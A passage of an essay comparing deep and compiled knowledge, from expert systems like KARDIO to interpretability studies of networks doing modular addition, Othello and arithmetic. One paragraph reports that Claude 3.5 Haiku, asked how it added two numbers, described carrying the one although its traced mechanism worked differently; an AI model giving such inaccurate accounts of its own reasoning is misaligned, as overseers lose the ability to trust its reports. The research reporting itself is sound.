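In the 1980s, people who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, used "deep knowledge" in roughly this sense. According to *A Review of Recent Developments Relating to Deep Knowledge Expert Systems*, researchers coined the term for knowledge derived from an explicit model of the domain, which most expert systems lacked. *Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information Retrieval* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) contrasts deep knowledge with the "compiled" knowledge in the medical programs of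 the time, which linked symptoms directly to diseases. For example, one rule counts a high level of the liver enzyme SGOT as evidence for cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile. The program only stores such links, whereas a person who understands the liver could often derive them.

A deep model doesn't have to be based on physics. In *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, Chandrasekaran, Sticklen and Smith (1987) distinguish models based on scientific first principles from models that describe qualitatively how a system works. A mechanic's understanding of an engine would be a qualitative model.

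Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1982), in *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, argued that hard diagnoses don't require a deep model. Given the underlying medical knowledge, they said, one can compile everything that diagnosis needs into a separate structure, which can then solve every diagnostic problem within its scope efficiently without using the underlying knowledge. Chandrasekaran's group also wrote a compiler that turned a description of how a household buzzer works into a program that diagnoses its faults.

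KARDIO allows a direct comparison. The program diagnoses heart rhythm disorders from a description of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Mozetič explains in *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO* that the medical literature didn't systematically describe the ECGs of patients with several disorders at once, and that no simple rule predicted those ECGs from the ECGs of the separate disorders. KARDIO's makers therefore couldn't write the diagnostic rules directly. Instead, they built a causal model of the heart, with parts that generate impulses, conduct them, add them together and turn them into ECG features.

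Running this model on 943 single and combined disorders produced an answer table of 5,240 disorder-ECG pairs. A learning program then compressed the table into if-then rules. Mozetič compared the table, the rules, and a version of the model that works at four levels of detail.

| Form of knowledge | Space (kilobytes) | Average time per ECG (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 15 | 50.35 |
| Causal model at four levels of detail | 45 | 2.67 |
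| Answer table | 750 | 0.22 |
| Compressed rules | 25 | 0.55 |

The causal model is slow at diagnosis because it works from disorders to ECGs, so the program has to try all 943 disorders for each patient. The rules reach the same diagnoses as the table, run about 90 times faster than the model, and take up a thirtieth of the table's space. Chandrasekaran and Mittal were therefore right within this scope.

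The causal model still has advantages. Without it there would have been no rules. It also gives better explanations, since Mozetič found many of the compressed rules too complex to understand easily. If a new drug changed how one part of the heart conducts impulses, an engineer could edit that part of the model, but she would have to generate and compress the table again because the change might affect any number of rules.

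Randy Davis objected that compiling is mostly futile, because nobody can work out every possible diagnosis in advance except in trivial cases. A device with 40 parts that can each work or fail has about a trillion combinations of working and failed parts. Keller's *In Defense of Compilation* (1990) replied that the compiled rules needn't cover everything, because a system can use them for the cases they fit and go back to the model for the rest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also thought a causal model is needed when some of the compiled knowledge is missing. That will happen often in a large domain, so a compiled system can equal a deep one only within limits that somebody chose beforehand.

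### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have to find out what mechanism training has produced in a neural network, whereas an engineer who builds a causal model knows it is there. Their clearest success is with addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs.

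Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. The network represents a number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle and combines those of a and b with standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

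The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores lower. The network doesn't need to take the remainder separately, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the right answer barely stands out. With k = 40, the same answer scores −0.61. The network adds the scores for several values of k, which makes the right answer stand out clearly.

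This mechanism satisfies the mirroring equation. Adding b to a number in the domain corresponds to rotating by wb in the network, and the network uses the same operation for all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the analysis by removing particular frequencies from the network's computation and observing the effect.

David Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He trained it on 60% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the test pairs for a long time before its accuracy on them suddenly rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside their network was much more gradual. The rotation mechanism had been growing while test accuracy was still poor, and training later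 removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed the mechanism until it was nearly complete.

The result also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training that favours simpler solutions. Freeborn notes that without this penalty, the network goes on memorising indefinitely. Under the mechanism account, we judge the finished network, but an inductive bias in training helped to produce the mechanism.

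### Othello boards and sums in language models

Othello is a harder case because the board changes so much: when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained separate, small networks to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal numbers. Freeborn reports that the best of these networks misread only about 2% of squares, while similar networks failed on an untrained transformer.

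Li and colleagues also tested whether the transformer uses this information. They altered its internal numbers until the read-out showed a different disc on one square, but left the list of moves unchanged. The transformer's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that can't occur in a real game. This is much stronger evidence than the read-out alone, because it shows that the predictions depend on the internal board.

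Researchers then studied how such a network computes the board. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), describes many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one unit responded to a move on a particular square when two neighbouring squares were occupied, but this rule did not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also used a single general algorithm, but their best guess was that it didn't.

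The two findings are compatible. A network can keep a record of the board and use it to predict moves, while still updating that record with a large collection of local rules. Such a collection could even get every flip right. A move flips a line of discs only if another disc of the player's colour stands at the far end. On the standard board, there are 960 ways to choose a square for the move and a far-end square at least two steps away in a straight line, so 960 rules, one for each choice, would be enough.

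Those rules would satisfy the mirroring equation as well as a human player's single rule does. On a ten-by-ten board, however, a person could continue as before, but the 960 rules wouldn't cover the new squares. Addition also has cases between a general rule and an answer table. The general carrying rule needs 200 entries, which it reuses in every column. A calculator with a separate copy for each of 20 columns would have 4,000 entries, while an answer table would need 10⁴⁰. The calculator would add all 20-digit numbers correctly but have no entries for a twenty-first column.

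The difference between a general mechanism and a collection of heuristics seems best treated as a matter of degree. A mechanism is more general if each of its parts helps predict more of the domain. A collection of heuristics may also fail to cover some cases, which is a separate and more serious fault than being less general.

The language models Freeborn discusses are more likely to fail at arithmetic as the numbers get larger. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied combined many heuristics, such as one that responds when a number falls in a certain range, rather than memorising sums or following a general rule. A few rough heuristics can be enough to identify an answer. For 36 + 59, one might favour answers in the nineties and another answers ending in 5, which leaves only 95.

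Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, so a model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence about its mechanism.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found something closer to a general method. Three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix and seemed to add them by rotation, much as the network for addition modulo 113 does. This method and a collection of heuristics may partly be different descriptions of the same computation. A rotation that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, so a researcher who examined individual units could reasonably call it a last-digit heuristic. Whether a network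 contains one mechanism or many thus depends partly on the level of description.

### Systematic understanding and its fractures

Freeborn gives the most detailed recent version of the mechanism account. He defines a system as understanding a property of some target, such as which moves are legal in Othello, if it meets four conditions.

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
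2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model's parts to the target's. In a neural network, these include the fixed way of turning a situation into inputs and outputs into claims.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect, only good enough for its purpose. The second condition excludes answer tables, and Freeborn suggests two ways to check whether a system meets it. One is to change features that don't affect the property, such as the background of a photograph, and see whether the prediction stays the same. The other is to check whether the system's description grows in proportion to the number of examples, as a list would.

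Both checks give graded results, so understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a force. Under the mechanism account, one predictor can therefore rank above another that makes the same forecasts for a single planet.

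Freeborn also trained two small networks on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. The other had to fit an orbit that obeyed Kepler's laws. Its fit gave an eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit is from a circle, of about 0.096 (the modern figure is 0.093) and a period of 687.05 days, which is also close to the modern figure. But the elliptical shape was built in, so the network only had to find which ellipse fit the data. Freeborn accepts that it is debatable how much of this understanding belongs to the network. That question matters for Chollet's measure of intelligence, but on the mechanism account a built-in model counts as much as a learned one, as it does for the carrying calculator.

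The fourth condition causes more trouble. In another of Freeborn's examples, a network learns a quantity that is zero exactly on the surface of a ring. A separate program reconstructs the surface from the network's outputs and finds that it has one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this. The network by itself only returns a number for each point in space. Freeborn's main text includes the program in the system, but one of his footnotes describes the reconstruction as a tool of the human investigator. If the program is only the investigator's tool, the system never derives the number of holes.Avoiding this by counting the program as part of the system means we need a limit on what people may attach to a network before crediting the whole with understanding. Freeborn requires that such attachments be fixed in advance and run automatically, but a table of planetary positions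 with a force calculator permanently attached would meet this requirement too.

Freeborn's main claim about deep learning, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, is that networks often track real regularities, but usually with a patchwork of local solutions instead of a few principles that they use everywhere. He expects that the quantities inside a network may not correspond to the domain's natural ones, and that a small, irrelevant change can push an input into a region where a different local solution applies. He also expects that some of the solutions depend on regularities that hold only in the training data, and that networks tend to mix several factors together across many units, which makes it hard to change or reuse one factor alone.

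He gives three reasons why this should be common. Large networks are flexible enough to fit data with a patchwork of heuristics. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to find local solutions first. Once the error is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise. Weight decay supplied some of that pressure in the modular-addition experiment.

Freeborn describes the result with a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it gives no support to the others. In a shift cipher, a single rule covers every letter, so learning how one letter is encoded reveals the rest. A learner with a monstrous theory of the cipher would have to discover each letter separately. This connects the mechanism account with inductive bias, because a unified mechanism, if it is still open to revision, lets a learner get more from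 each example.

The hypothesis fits the uneven performance of many networks, but it would be hard to refute because Freeborn allows that some networks achieve unity and doesn't estimate how many. His worked examples are small, and he leaves most questions about language models aside. He thinks researchers must first ask whether such a model understands language, and then whether that gives it any understanding of the world.

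### Identical outputs, different organisation

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues demonstrate fracture more directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point as input and outputs its colour, so one can display each unit's contribution as a picture too. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from them over many generations. The researchers then used standard training to make other networks reproduce the same pictures.

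The two networks produced matching outputs but represented them differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. In the network from standard training, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised structure a "fractured entangled representation".

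The two calculators also respond differently to damage. If a fault makes the carrying calculator write 3 instead of 2 as the last digit of 7 + 5, about one in ten of its 20-digit sums will be wrong. One wrong entry in the answer table spoils only one sum out of 10⁴⁰. The table is more robust to this kind of fault, but an engineer who wanted to change how it adds would have to rewrite the whole table, whereas she could change the carrying calculator with a few edits to its rule.

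Kumar and colleagues suspect that entangled organisation harms generalisation and later learning in large models. A handful of networks that each draw one picture can't establish this, but the experiment does suggest that further training could reveal a hidden difference between networks. A network that can open the skull's mouth by changing one weight should learn to draw the open mouth more easily than a network that has to change hundreds. If so, the two networks have different inductive biases.

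Some differences in mechanism may never matter, even for learning. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in design or starting weights can lead networks to different methods of modular addition. Some use the rotation method. Others, roughly, take the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle and work out the answer from its direction. Both methods use the circular structure of the problem, so it would be strange to call only one deep. The mechanism account should therefore require a predictor to mirror the domain's structure, but not to use a particular method.

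### When readable knowledge goes unused

Researchers can also credit a network with knowledge it doesn't have. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough read-out could reconstruct the board from the raw list of moves alone. The comparison with an untrained transformer helps to rule this out, and so does limiting read-outs to simple weighted sums.

A model may not use information in its answers even when a simple read-out can recover it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. It paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge of an answer by the share of pairs in which the correct one scored higher. It compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a linear read-out of the model's internal numbers.

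The read-out did better for all three language models in the main study, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 but only 14% for Meta's Llama 3. For 9% of the questions, the read-out ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Part of this may be the difference between recognising and recalling. In those cases, the read-out could rank the correct answer only after Gekhman and colleagues had added it to the list, much as people can recognise a name they can't recall. This doesn't explain the 40% gap, however, because both methods ranked the same lists. The models evidently contained some information about the right answers that had little influence on their output.

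On the mechanism account, that information doesn't give these models deep knowledge, because they don't use it to produce their answers. Reading information out of a model is therefore never enough to establish deep knowledge. Establishing it also requires interventions like those on the Othello network, where changing the internal state changes the answers as the domain's rules require.

### Where the two accounts disagree

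The network that adds modulo 113 has an excellent mechanism, but training it took about 7,700 examples. A person who expected addition with a remainder would need only one. If 110 and 5 give 2, the divisor must divide 115 − 2 = 113, and since 113 is prime, the divisor is 113. The training procedure clearly had no such bias toward this kind of addition. The finished network might still learn addition modulo 109 from a few examples, but there is no particular reason to expect this, because its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a circle. On the mechanism account, the network has deep knowledge of its one task whether or not it can learn related ones, while on the inductive-bias account it has deep knowledge only if it does well on related tasks.

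The mechanism account seems right about people who can no longer learn. If an injury left a chemist unable to form new memories, but she could still work out reactions from the structure of molecules as well as ever, it would be odd to deny that she understands chemistry. Her ability to derive the reactions is already good evidence of understanding, so a defender of the inductive-bias account would miss the point by replying that she still learns within a conversation, as a language model does from examples in its input.

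The accounts also give different results for the learner that looks for farm stickers on every island. It has deep knowledge by the inductive-bias definition, but it is shallow on the mechanism account, because its internal steps don't mirror anything that makes a papaya taste good. Most people also judge it to be shallow.

The mechanism account is much harder to apply to large language models. Researchers have traced how some of them add small numbers, but this took considerable effort and led to competing descriptions. We can test how a model learns from a few examples without looking inside it. For instance, ARC Prize's action counts are evidence that GPT-6 Astra's bias suits unfamiliar games, but they don't show whether it works out the rules with one general method or many local ones.
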